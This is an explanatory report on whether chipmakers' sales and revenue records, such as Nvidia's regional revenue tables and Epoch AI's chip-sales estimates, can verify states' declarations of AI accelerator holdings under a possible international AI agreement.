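# Vendor sales and revenue records as evidence of national AI accelerator holdings

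## What a chipmaker's records show and what a national declaration needs

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors for AI work in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. The most capable AI systems run on very large numbers of them, so many proposals for international agreements on AI would have each state formally declare the AI chips it holds. Someone would then have to check that the state left nothing out. One way is for an inspector to add up sales to the country and compare the total with the declaration, since chipmakers and server makers (companies such as Dell, Supermicro or Foxconn, which build chips into servers and sell them on) know what they shipped and whom they billed.

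No treaty of this kind is in force, but companies already keep these records for their own purposes. The trade they cover is very large. Nvidia, the leading seller, reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the three months to April 26, 2026, in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator.

### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares 95,000 accelerators and gives a serial number and an address for each. Inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random, visit the addresses and find all 60 chips. This is good evidence that the declaration is correct, meaning that the chips on it exist and are where the state says they are, but it is no evidence that the declaration is complete. If the state has another 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, even a very large sample drawn from the list will not include them.

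Inspectors can instead draw serial numbers at random from the sellers' records. If those records cover all 100,000 chips that went to the country, and the declaration omits one in twenty, a sample of n chips includes at least one undeclared chip with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 95% for 60 chips. Finding an undeclared chip does not prove cheating, since it may have burned out or its owner may have sold it abroad, but the state then has to account for that specific chip.

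This works because the seller wrote its list for invoicing, tax and warranty claims, without the declaring state's involvement. The argument is weaker where the seller answers to the declaring state, as a domestic chipmaker might. It also relies on the strong assumption that the list is complete and puts each chip in the right country.

Nuclear inspectors ran into the same distinction decades ago. Richard Hooper, who managed a reform of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote in the IAEA's Bulletin (2003) that when a state first joined, the agency used to verify that its initial report was correct and tacitly assume that it was complete. Iraq's secret weapons program was discovered in the early 1990s, and from 1991, starting with South Africa, inspectors routinely tested completeness too. They reviewed facilities' operating histories, compared declared material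 with other information they had, and asked the state to resolve any inconsistency. South Africa cooperated through a long, difficult, and ultimately successful process. North Korea cooperated until problems surfaced, and in 2003 the agency still could not say whether that country's initial report was complete. Outside information was enough to raise the questions in both countries, but settling them required the state's help. A later IAEA report (2013) describes checking both correctness and completeness as the agency's right and obligation.

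*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats a chip registry as the counterpart of nuclear material accounting, but points out that uranium is radioactive and chips are not, so detectors at a border will not pick them up. Enrichment plants also release particles that inspectors can collect and analyze, and chips leave nothing comparable. Inspectors therefore have to rely more on paperwork for chips than for uranium.

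### The path of one chip

Nvidia designs its accelerators and pays other companies to make them. The *Business* chapter of Nvidia's annual report for the year ending January 2026 names the main ones. TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory. Contractors such as Hon Hai (the parent of Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products.

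A foundry's books record the number of wafers and the price of each. An inspector can use them to estimate how many chips could exist, allowing for those that fail, but not where the chips went. The finished board normally gets its serial number around assembly and testing, and from then on companies can keep serial-level records, which track individual items rather than only quantities or sums of money.

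The chipmaker then makes the first sale and records it in its own books. Nvidia's records of this sale cover the model, quantity, price, billing address and shipping address. The buyer may not be the company that will use the chip. In its quarterly report, Nvidia separates direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy its products through someone else. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, system integrators, and some cloud companies and AI developers.

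*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chips reach end customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server makers such as Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and others go through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They work with resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world.

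Each stop changes what the records look like:

- The server maker turns the chip into a component. Its invoice lists servers, so anyone counting chips has to know how many go into each model. Its factory records may link the serial number of each board to the serial number of the server around it, which makes the server maker an important witness.
- The distributor records how many servers it sold to which reseller, at what price, and where it sent them.
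- The reseller's invoice may be the only commercial document that names the final buyer. A small reseller has little reason to pass that name back up to Nvidia.
- The data center operator logs the delivery and usually enters each server in an inventory, with its serial number, building and rack.

Shipping the goods creates a second set of records. A company exporting from the United States files the shipment details electronically with the government before the goods leave. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can see these filings, as can the Census Bureau and the customs service, but the public cannot. The carrier issues an air waybill or a bill of lading describing the contents and the parties, and the receiving warehouse records what arrived.

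Only the data center's inventory shows where the chip is running, and that inventory belongs to the buyer. A state would presumably compile its declaration from such inventories, so they are a poor check on the declaration. The chipmaker's records are far more independent, but they contain the least information about where the chip ended up.

### Which country does a sale belong to?

In a hypothetical order, a Japanese company buys 4,000 accelerators directly from Nvidia, and its purchasing subsidiary in Ireland pays the bill. Nvidia sends the chips to a contractor in Mexico, who builds them into servers (Nvidia notes that some direct customers use outside integrators in this way). The servers go into a data center in Malaysia, and the Japanese company rents them over the internet to an AI developer in Brazil.

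| Meaning of "location" | Country in this order |
|---|---|
| Billing location: where the vendor sends the invoice | Ireland |
| Headquarters location: where the buying company has its head office | Japan |
| Ship-to location: where the vendor physically sends the goods | Mexico |
| Installed location: where the chip is running or stored | Malaysia |
| Remote user's country: where the person renting the chip sits | Brazil |

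All five answers are true. An inspector who mistakes the billing column for the installed column will accuse Ireland of hiding 4,000 chips and never ask Malaysia about them. Nvidia's revenue billed through Singapore is the best-known real example of figures that invite this confusion.

Nvidia now reports revenue by where its customers are headquartered, and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. It attributes $63.8 billion of the quarter's revenue to the United States and $12.0 billion to Taiwan. Several of the big server makers are based in Taiwan, so much of its share is probably hardware that they will sell to others. If the Japanese company in the example had bought finished servers from a Taiwanese firm, Nvidia's customer would have been that firm, and Nvidia would probably have counted the revenue under Taiwan.

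The treaty's wording determines which column a declaration needs. Nuclear safeguards cover material in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control. If the same wording applied to chips, the 4,000 accelerators could count as Malaysia's (territory) or Japan's (control, through the owner). If Malaysia leaves them out because the owner is foreign, and Japan leaves them out because they are abroad, neither state declares them, even though both report honestly. If both states count them, the world total is too high. Installed location seems the most natural basis because inspectors can visit it, but it is also the information a chipmaker's records are least likely to contain.

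### Proposals for chip accounting

The idea of accounting for chips the way inspectors account for uranium goes back at least to 2023. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, proposed a fairly detailed version that built on earlier work by Yonadav Shavit. States would ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip in their territory has a unique identifier. They would report each chip's existence, location and specifications to an international organization, keep that information up to date, and also report the machines that make the chips. Data-center chips could only be in factories, data centers, storage sites, disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time.

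Inspectors would check that these accounts are correct and complete. To check correctness, they would pick a random sample of identifiers listed at a site and ask the operator to produce those chips. An operator might claim that a missing chip had left the day before, so Baker suggests a minimum holding period between receiving chips and shipping them out. To check completeness, inspectors would count the chips in server rooms and look for any that the state had not reported. They would also meter production at the factories, monitor purchases of materials and check what leaves. Baker says the scheme is "not a policy suggestion". It is meant to show that reliable accounting could rest mainly on methods that have already worked in nuclear arms control.

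Sellers' records play only a small part in that design but are more central in later work. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods, including the use of customs data and inspections that match chip identifiers with declared inventories. A surge of chip imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need would be a warning sign. They also note that a state could get around this check by making chips at home or using older ones.

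Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should track chips rather than data centers. A state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Several such clusters could also train one AI system together, so even small sites matter. The supply chain is much easier to watch because fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of chip owners and locations, updated at every sale, and think governments could set one up in under a year. Millions of chips are already in circulation, and these would be harder to track. Scher and Thiergart know of no central tracking of them, only public estimates that are often very uncertain.

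*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chipmakers and their suppliers report production volumes and sales to an international body. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs, customs and shipping papers, and data from large buyers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. Similar measures are common in the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), with seven including a chip location registry and six including production tracking.

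They also point out that if tracking of new chips works, the search for hidden chips only has to cover those that existed when the agreement began. The companies' past records might show sales from before then, which a registry starting on that day cannot reconstruct. This is presumably why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would collect several years of those records.

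### Where the trail goes cold

The main doubt about relying on a chipmaker's records is that they stop at the first sale. Avellar and Grunewald consider tracing a random sample of chips through documents from manufacturer to final facility, and conclude that following every chip is not feasible because the trail crosses too many countries and intermediaries. They would only check that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers. They rate even this narrower check as having low effectiveness, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

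US export rules give sellers only a limited reason to track chips after a sale. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them. They must ask questions when they see red flags and may not deliberately avoid finding out, but they do not have to keep tracking each chip. Foreign resellers remain liable under US law, but their liability does not add a chip's new location to Nvidia's records.

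Avellar and Grunewald are writing about export controls, where one government has to work with companies in countries that may not cooperate. A treaty could remove some of this difficulty by obliging its members to disclose the records of their own distributors and resellers. Some difficulty would remain, because export filings add up what went to a buyer over the years and don't show what the buyer still has. US record-keeping rules do not generally require a current inventory either, although operators in one special BIS program for data centers must keep one and report twice a year.

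It is hard to tell from public figures how much of the market this affects. Three direct customers made up 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, so an inspector could cover more than half of the revenue by questioning three companies. But Nvidia does not name the customers in those figures, and if they are server makers, the inspector would be only one step further along the supply chain.

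Estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, roughly indicate the size of the gap. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Locating the chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch's catalog of data centers, which only aimed to cover large sites, accounts for 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even 100,000 would fill twenty clusters of the size that Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide.

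## Turning a vendor's revenue into a number of chips

Chipmakers report their revenue, but seldom how many chips they sell. An inspector with full access to a vendor's order books could count the chips sold, but an outside estimate would still be useful, because checking a declaration against the vendor's list assumes that the list is complete. If Nvidia handed over three million serial numbers and its revenue implied four million chips, the inspector would know to ask about the rest. The most detailed public estimates are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database built from financial reports, company statements and press coverage.

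### The calculation

For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses what amounts to one formula, applied to each quarter and each chip model:

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share ÷ average price

The figure for compute revenue comes from Nvidia's accounts, which split data center revenue into compute and networking (the cables and switches that connect chips). In the year to January 2025, compute made up $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion in data center revenue. About $2 billion of compute revenue in 2024 came from software and cloud rental, so the model counts 95% to 99% of compute revenue as hardware.

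The next step is to split the hardware revenue by chip model. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give many details when they discuss quarterly results. For example, they said that Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of data center compute revenue in the following quarter. Revenue at AMD, an Nvidia competitor, is harder to split because the company reports its accelerators together with its ordinary server processors. The main evidence for 2024 is a statement that AMD's accelerator revenue exceeded $5 billion.

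Dividing a chip's revenue by its price gives the number sold. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, is an easy case because its revenue for one quarter, $4.6 billion in spring 2025, is known. Epoch AI puts its price that year between $10,000 and $13,000, so Nvidia sold between 354,000 and 460,000 H20s that quarter.

Prices for the H100 are less certain. Press and analyst reports range from about $20,000 to $40,000, and it is often unclear whether a figure is for the bare chip or a share of a complete server. A server with eight H100s costs roughly 38% more than the eight chips alone. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, which raises its revenue per chip, but most buyers appear to get their servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro. The model therefore uses a price range for each year: $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000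 in 2025.

Because the inputs are uncertain, a single answer would look too precise. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing a price, a hardware share and a product mix at random from their ranges. The middle 90% of the answers form the reported interval. For H100s and H200s sold in the third quarter of 2024, the median is 791,000 and the interval runs from 676,000 to 930,000. Most intervals in the database are wider, with the top about twice the bottom. The intervals also depend on the input ranges being right, so a wrong price that every analyst repeats would affect every run.

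### Nvidia's own numbers

The best public evidence is for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion through October, excluding China. That is an average of $25,000 per chip.

Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to the same chips. That comes to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000, so a $5,000 difference in price changes the estimate by about 800,000 chips. The lower count seems more likely, since an executive might well round 4.2 million down to 4 million but would hardly do the same with 5 million.

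The source of the extra $26 billion is unclear. Some of it may be rounding. Nvidia's compute revenue also includes some server equipment, which Huang may have left out. The model omits the L40, a less powerful data center chip, so it counts any L40 revenue as Hopper revenue, but one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. The model may also assign too little revenue to software, Blackwell or the A100, Hopper's predecessor.

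Huang also gave a figure for Blackwell. His slide showed 6 million GPUs, but according to the small print, Nvidia was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately. The usual count is 3 million, so an inspector who missed the small print would look for twice as many chips as there were.

| Chips sold through October 2025, excluding China | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
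|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | about 8% too high |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | about 15% too low |

The Hopper estimate is too high and the Blackwell estimate too low, so the model may be attributing some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. This probably explains only part of the error. At about $28,000 each, the 300,000 extra Hoppers account for $8.4 billion, which would buy about 210,000 Blackwells at $40,000 each, but the Blackwell estimate is 460,000 too low. The Blackwell price may also be too high, because it is based on large systems that pair the chips with Nvidia's own processors, and chips sold outside those systems are somewhat cheaper. Rounding is an unlikely cause, because 2.54 million chips would have appeared on the slide as about 5 million, not 6 million.

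The Hopper result is also weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a programming error that had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. The corrected model estimated more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which returned the total almost to its earlier value. The disclosure was therefore partly an input to the estimate it was supposed to test. Epoch AI reports no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% miss there is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy. Even that comparison takes both the revenue and the chip count from Nvidia, so it would not reveal whether a vendor had understated both.

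An estimate with a 15% error is accurate enough to follow the industry's growth, but not to detect that a state has declared only 95,000 of its 100,000 chips.

### Chips that companies make for themselves

The formula works only for a vendor that books a sale for each chip. Google designs its TPUs and until recently kept them in its own data centers, renting some out through its cloud, so its accounts contain no ordinary TPU sales. But Google buys the chips from Broadcom, whose revenue is public. Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer, TSMC.

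Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Broadcom's executives have said that custom accelerators make up roughly 65% to 70% of this kind of revenue, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customer besides Google was Meta, which spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Meta disclosed that figure because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting it leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

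Google does not publish the price it pays, so the model estimates it by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of making each TPU. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The margin could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 65%, so the same chip could sell for between $2,000 and about $2,860. This uncertainty in the margin alone can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%.

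The mix of TPU versions is uncertain too. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about margins and how quickly Google moved to newer versions. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%.

Broadcom's revenue has since become harder to divide. Its AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta among its growing shipments, in addition to Google's own TPUs. But Google has begun to sell TPU systems to outside customers, and SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs. Those deals should leave ordinary sales records. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments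 doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter.

Amazon's accounts are even less useful, because Amazon owns the company that designs its Trainium chips and the public revenue comes from renting them out. Epoch AI first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips using satellite images and Amazon's statements, which suggested that two large sites serving the AI developer Anthropic held about 1 million of them. It then had to judge what share of Anthropic's chips were at those sites and what share of Amazon's whole stock Anthropic used, which led to an estimate of 2.5 million chips in total.

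In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI's estimate had been about 1.8 times that number, and in a January note in its data table it was relatively confident that the total was above 2 million. Epoch AI switched to Amazon's number in March. That number is still a little ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the count may be from early February instead of the end of December.

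One sentence from Amazon provided more information than all the work on satellite images. A treaty could not rely on sales records for chips like Amazon's, so it would have to require the companies to report how many they make, or get the numbers from their manufacturers.

### Checking the total against components

Manufacturers' records are another way to test the estimates. An accelerator needs silicon cut from a wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging process that joins them. Epoch AI calculates how much silicon, HBM and packaging the chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon would have required, and compares this with what suppliers could provide.

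For silicon, the calculation is:

wafers needed = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of silicon that works × share that survives packaging)

Suppose a wafer has room for the silicon of 30 chips, 70% of that silicon works, and 95% of the packages succeed. Each wafer then yields about 20 finished chips, so a million chips need about 50,000 wafers. The supply figures are also estimates. The researchers estimate the number of wafers sold by dividing TSMC's published revenue from each type of wafer by an assumed price. They use industry reports of capacity for packaging and suppliers' market-size figures for memory.

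In 2025, the four companies' chips are estimated to have used about 90% of the world's HBM by value, 87% of TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging and 10% of its advanced wafers. Memory and packaging supply therefore limit how many chips could have been made. If the real number were a quarter higher than estimated, with the same mix of models, the chips would have needed more memory than the whole industry is thought to have supplied. Wafer supply sets no useful limit, because TSMC could have made several times as many accelerators with the wafers it used for phones and other products. The memory and packaging limits also can't reveal an overestimate that falls below them.

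The component model starts from the same chip totals, so it isn't an independent count. Its agreement with outside figures is more reassuring. The bank JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. Their estimates for TPUs are further apart, at 70,000 wafers from JP Morgan and 51,000 from Epoch AI, although the bank's figure may include other chips that Broadcom makes. Nvidia's inventory provides another check. When the United States restricted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. At the estimated production cost, this is 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that others had reported.

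An inspector might be most interested in the components that no known chip accounts for. In the last quarter of 2024, 36% of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, did not go into the four companies' chips. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory at the time, before new US export controls took effect. In the next quarter, the unexplained share fell to 15%. A secret accelerator program that bought its memory on the world market could produce a similar gap if it were large enough. A small one would be indistinguishable from purchases by other customers, unused capacity and errors in the model.

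### When a chip enters the accounts

Components are produced before the chip is sold, so the component model has to date them earlier than the revenue. It assumes that TSMC finishes the silicon about ten weeks before the sale and that packaging begins about eight weeks before it. The model therefore assigns most of the components in chips sold in the second quarter to the first quarter.

Some chips stay in stock much longer before they are sold. In January 2026 Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory, including $8.8 billion of finished products, valued at what they cost to make. According to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI, about 700,000 H200s were in stock at the end of 2025. Revenue records would miss all of these, although each is a working accelerator that some state would have to declare. The records can also miss new models. Nvidia began shipping its Rubin chips in 2026, but its accounts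 to the end of July contained no Rubin sales, according to Epoch AI.

Chips also take time to go into operation after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that vendors had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Assuming one quarter between sale and use, it estimates that about 16 million of these were operating. An inspector who compared total sales with the chips running in data centers could wrongly conclude that millions of chips were hidden.

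### The world total

Those totals are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing a chip's theoretical 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s, and a million H20s count as about 150,000.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The later figure of about 20 million includes more than 10 million sold in 2025. The total must be far higher by now. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that pace held throughout 2026, vendors would add around 25 million H100-equivalents, bringing the total to about 45 million.

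These figures still count chips that have failed or been retired. They leave out chips from smaller designers, which together probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Those designers' share of the number of chips could be larger, since Meta alone has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own, most of them probably much weaker than an H100. The estimates for Huawei combine outside analysts' figures, while those for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese vendor, start from the company's annual report.

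Part of the data for the third quarter of 2024, as Epoch AI estimated it in January 2026, looks like this:

| Chip | Number sold | 90% interval | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 791,000 | 676,000–930,000 | 791,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 274,000 | 212,000–354,000 | 41,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 358,000 | 216,000–535,000 | 71,000 |
| Google TPU v5p | 160,000 | 100,000–231,000 | 74,000 |
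| Google TPU v6e | 40,000 | 16,000–72,000 | 37,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 94,000 | 75,000–119,000 | 125,000 |

The data have no country column, so the 791,000 H100s and H200s could be almost anywhere. Only the H20 row suggests a country, because Nvidia designed that chip for sale in China.

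## Reading regional revenue: Nvidia's sales billed through Singapore

Nvidia does publish a country breakdown, but of revenue and not of chips. A short table in its accounts splits sales by region, and until late 2025 Nvidia sorted them by billing location. Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, gives these figures for the year to January 2025:

| Billing location | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
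| United States | $61.3 billion | 47% |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | 18% |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | 16% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | 13% |
| All other countries | $7.9 billion | 6% |

The table's Singapore line counts sales invoiced there, not hardware delivered there. If the table listed destinations, Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, would have taken in more Nvidia hardware that year than China did. Some reporters read the line as a destination from the start. Nvidia first listed Singapore separately in November 2023, with about $2.7 billion for one quarter, according to KrASIA's *Singapore joins China and the US as a key AI player*, which took the figure as a sign that the country could become a data center powerhouse. Data Center Dynamics wrote that Nvidia was "shipping a surprising amount of its products to Singapore" and calculated the spending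 per head.

### Where the invoice goes and where the chips go

The Japanese company in the earlier example paid through a subsidiary in Ireland. Many companies use an office in Singapore in the same way, and the old table counted their orders under Singapore even if no chips entered the country.

Nvidia calls this centralized invoicing. Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that technology companies put their billing and procurement offices in Singapore because of its favorable tax treaties with countries in the region, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026).

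For the year in the table, Nvidia also stated that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its total revenue. Total revenue was $130.5 billion, so the goods shipped to Singapore were worth less than $2.6 billion:

$23.7 billion billed − $2.6 billion shipped = $21.1 billion

At least $21.1 billion of the goods Nvidia billed to Singapore therefore went to other countries, and the table doesn't show which ones. The amount is larger if some of the goods that reached Singapore were billed to other countries.

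That sum is hard to convert into chips because, as Wccftech points out, the Singapore line also covers gaming and other products. Data center compute made up about 78% of Nvidia's revenue that year. If it made up the same share of the $21.1 billion, the missing destinations received about $16.5 billion of data center compute. At the H100 prices Epoch AI assumes for 2024, $25,000 to $32,000, that would be 520,000 to 660,000 chips.

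Even the small part that did go to Singapore matters for a declaration, because $2.6 billion would buy about 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each. Nvidia's filings called these shipments insignificant, which is reasonable in a report for investors.

In February 2025 Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, Tan See Leng, gave a lower figure, saying that products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). The rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no deliveries there. Applied to the same year's revenue, that share is less than $1.3 billion of goods, or about 52,000 H100s at most.

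Singapore's government had a reason to want a low number. *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says* (Gao and Heijmans, 2025) reported the statement while the US government was looking into how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained its chips, and American lawmakers were calling for strict licensing of sales to countries that would not curb shipments to China. The two figures are compatible, since anything under 1% is also under 2%. Tan's figure is an independent check on Nvidia's if it came from Singapore's own import records, but the agreement proves little if Nvidia supplied it.

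Nvidia was more specific about the quarter to July 2025, when customers with Singapore billing addresses accounted for $10.2 billion, or 22% of revenue. *NVIDIA Q2 2026*, an online analysis of the results, quotes a statement that more than 99% of the data center compute revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the United States. If so, other customers accounted for at most $102 million of it, or about 4,600 H100s at $22,000 each. But an American company can install its chips in Malaysia or Ireland, so the statement doesn't show where the chips are.

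### The same year on two bases

On November 19, 2025, Nvidia filed its report for the quarter to October. A new regional table sorted revenue by the location of customers' headquarters and had no line for Singapore. According to News Made Clear's *Did Singapore disappear from Nvidia’s revenue table without explanation?* (2026), Nvidia explained that customers often centralized their billing, while the products usually went somewhere else. It considered headquarters more representative of where its revenue came from.

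Nvidia also recalculated earlier periods, so the two methods can be compared on the same sales. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives the new figures for the year to January 2025.

| Year to January 2025 | By billing location | By headquarters location | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion | +$16.2 billion |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion | +$3.0 billion |
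| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion | +$7.9 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | included below | |
| All other countries | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion | −$27.2 billion, with Singapore |

No chip moved between the two columns. The method alone reduced the share of revenue from outside the United States from 53% to 41%.

The comparison also supports Nvidia's statement about Singapore. Companies headquartered in Singapore are now counted in the last line, so they bought at most $4.4 billion. Foreign companies must have accounted for at least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore. This minimum doesn't depend on the 2% shipping figure, although both numbers come from Nvidia.

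China's line grew by $7.9 billion, or almost half, so Chinese-headquartered companies must have bought at least that much through billing addresses outside China. The true amount could be higher, because any purchases that foreign companies made through billing offices in China left the line and offset part of the increase. An estimate of Chinese companies' purchases based on the old table would have missed almost a third of them.

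The extra $7.9 billion isn't evidence of smuggling. Chinese companies run data centers abroad, and Lenovo, a server maker headquartered in Hong Kong, sells worldwide. The revenue line also includes products unrelated to AI.

The next year's figures show how poorly the line can measure chips in China. In the year to January 2026, the line was $19.7 billion, including the $4.6 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia (2025) reported for the first quarter. The US government then began to require licenses, and Nvidia made only about $60 million from H20s sold under them. The remaining $15 billion or so came from other products.

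Gaming could explain much of the $15 billion, since companies in China and Hong Kong make many of the world's graphics cards and laptops. But Nvidia's sales outside data centers were only $22.2 billion worldwide, so gaming and similar products could explain the full amount only if Chinese-headquartered companies bought about two-thirds of them. Some of the money was probably spent on networking equipment, or on accelerators that these companies installed or resold in other countries.

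An inspector who divided the whole revenue line by the price of an H20 would look for 1.5 to 2 million chips in China, about four times as many as the disclosed H20 sales imply.

### Taiwan's share

Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, about a fifth of the total. Few of the chips they bought are likely to be running in Taiwan, because the large Taiwanese server makers build them into machines for other companies.

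In a footnote to the new table, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data center revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. The table's Taiwan line also includes other products, such as chips for graphics cards. Even if it were all data center revenue, only about $10.2 billion would be for end customers outside those regions, including in Taiwan.

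The footnote comes closer than the rest of the table to tracing chips beyond the first sale, but Nvidia does not explain how it made the estimate. The estimate also combines the United States and Europe, so an inspector could not use it to check a French declaration. "Based in" presumably refers again to the end customer's home country, not to where the chips are running.

The figure for the United States, $149.6 billion that year, has the same weakness but no footnote explaining it. Dell, Supermicro and HPE all have their headquarters in the United States and sell servers worldwide. If Dell sells a server to a bank in Frankfurt, Nvidia counts its sale of the chips inside as American revenue.

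Nvidia reports that one direct customer, which it does not name, accounted for 22% of the year's revenue, or about $47.5 billion. That is more than the entire Taiwan line, so this customer, the largest buyer, must also be headquartered in the United States. It matters a lot to an inspector whether the customer is a cloud company that keeps its chips or a server maker that resells them, but the table does not show which it is.

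### Why Nvidia changed the table

The change attracted little attention until November 2026, when Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, was in the news. Rogelberg (2026) noted in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, shortly before the change. Nvidia's report for the quarter to July showed Singapore revenue up 81% from a year earlier, and its next quarterly report had no Singapore line. Nvidia did not respond to questions about a connection. Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that correlation is not causation and that public information cannot settle whether the two were connected.

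News Made Clear found that Nvidia had explained the change, citing centralized billing, in the filing that introduced the new table. The journalist Nicole Perlroth was wrong to write that the company had given no reason, but News Made Clear agreed with Perlroth that the change made the older billing figures harder to follow.

Senators pressed Huang about the Singapore revenue at the December hearing. Dave McCormick said it had grown from $2 billion to $23 billion in two years, about twice as fast as the company. Angela Alsobrooks asked why Nvidia had stopped disclosing a market that generated 22% of its revenue. Huang replied that the company had changed the table to prevent this misunderstanding. He told another senator, "It has never been 22 percent."

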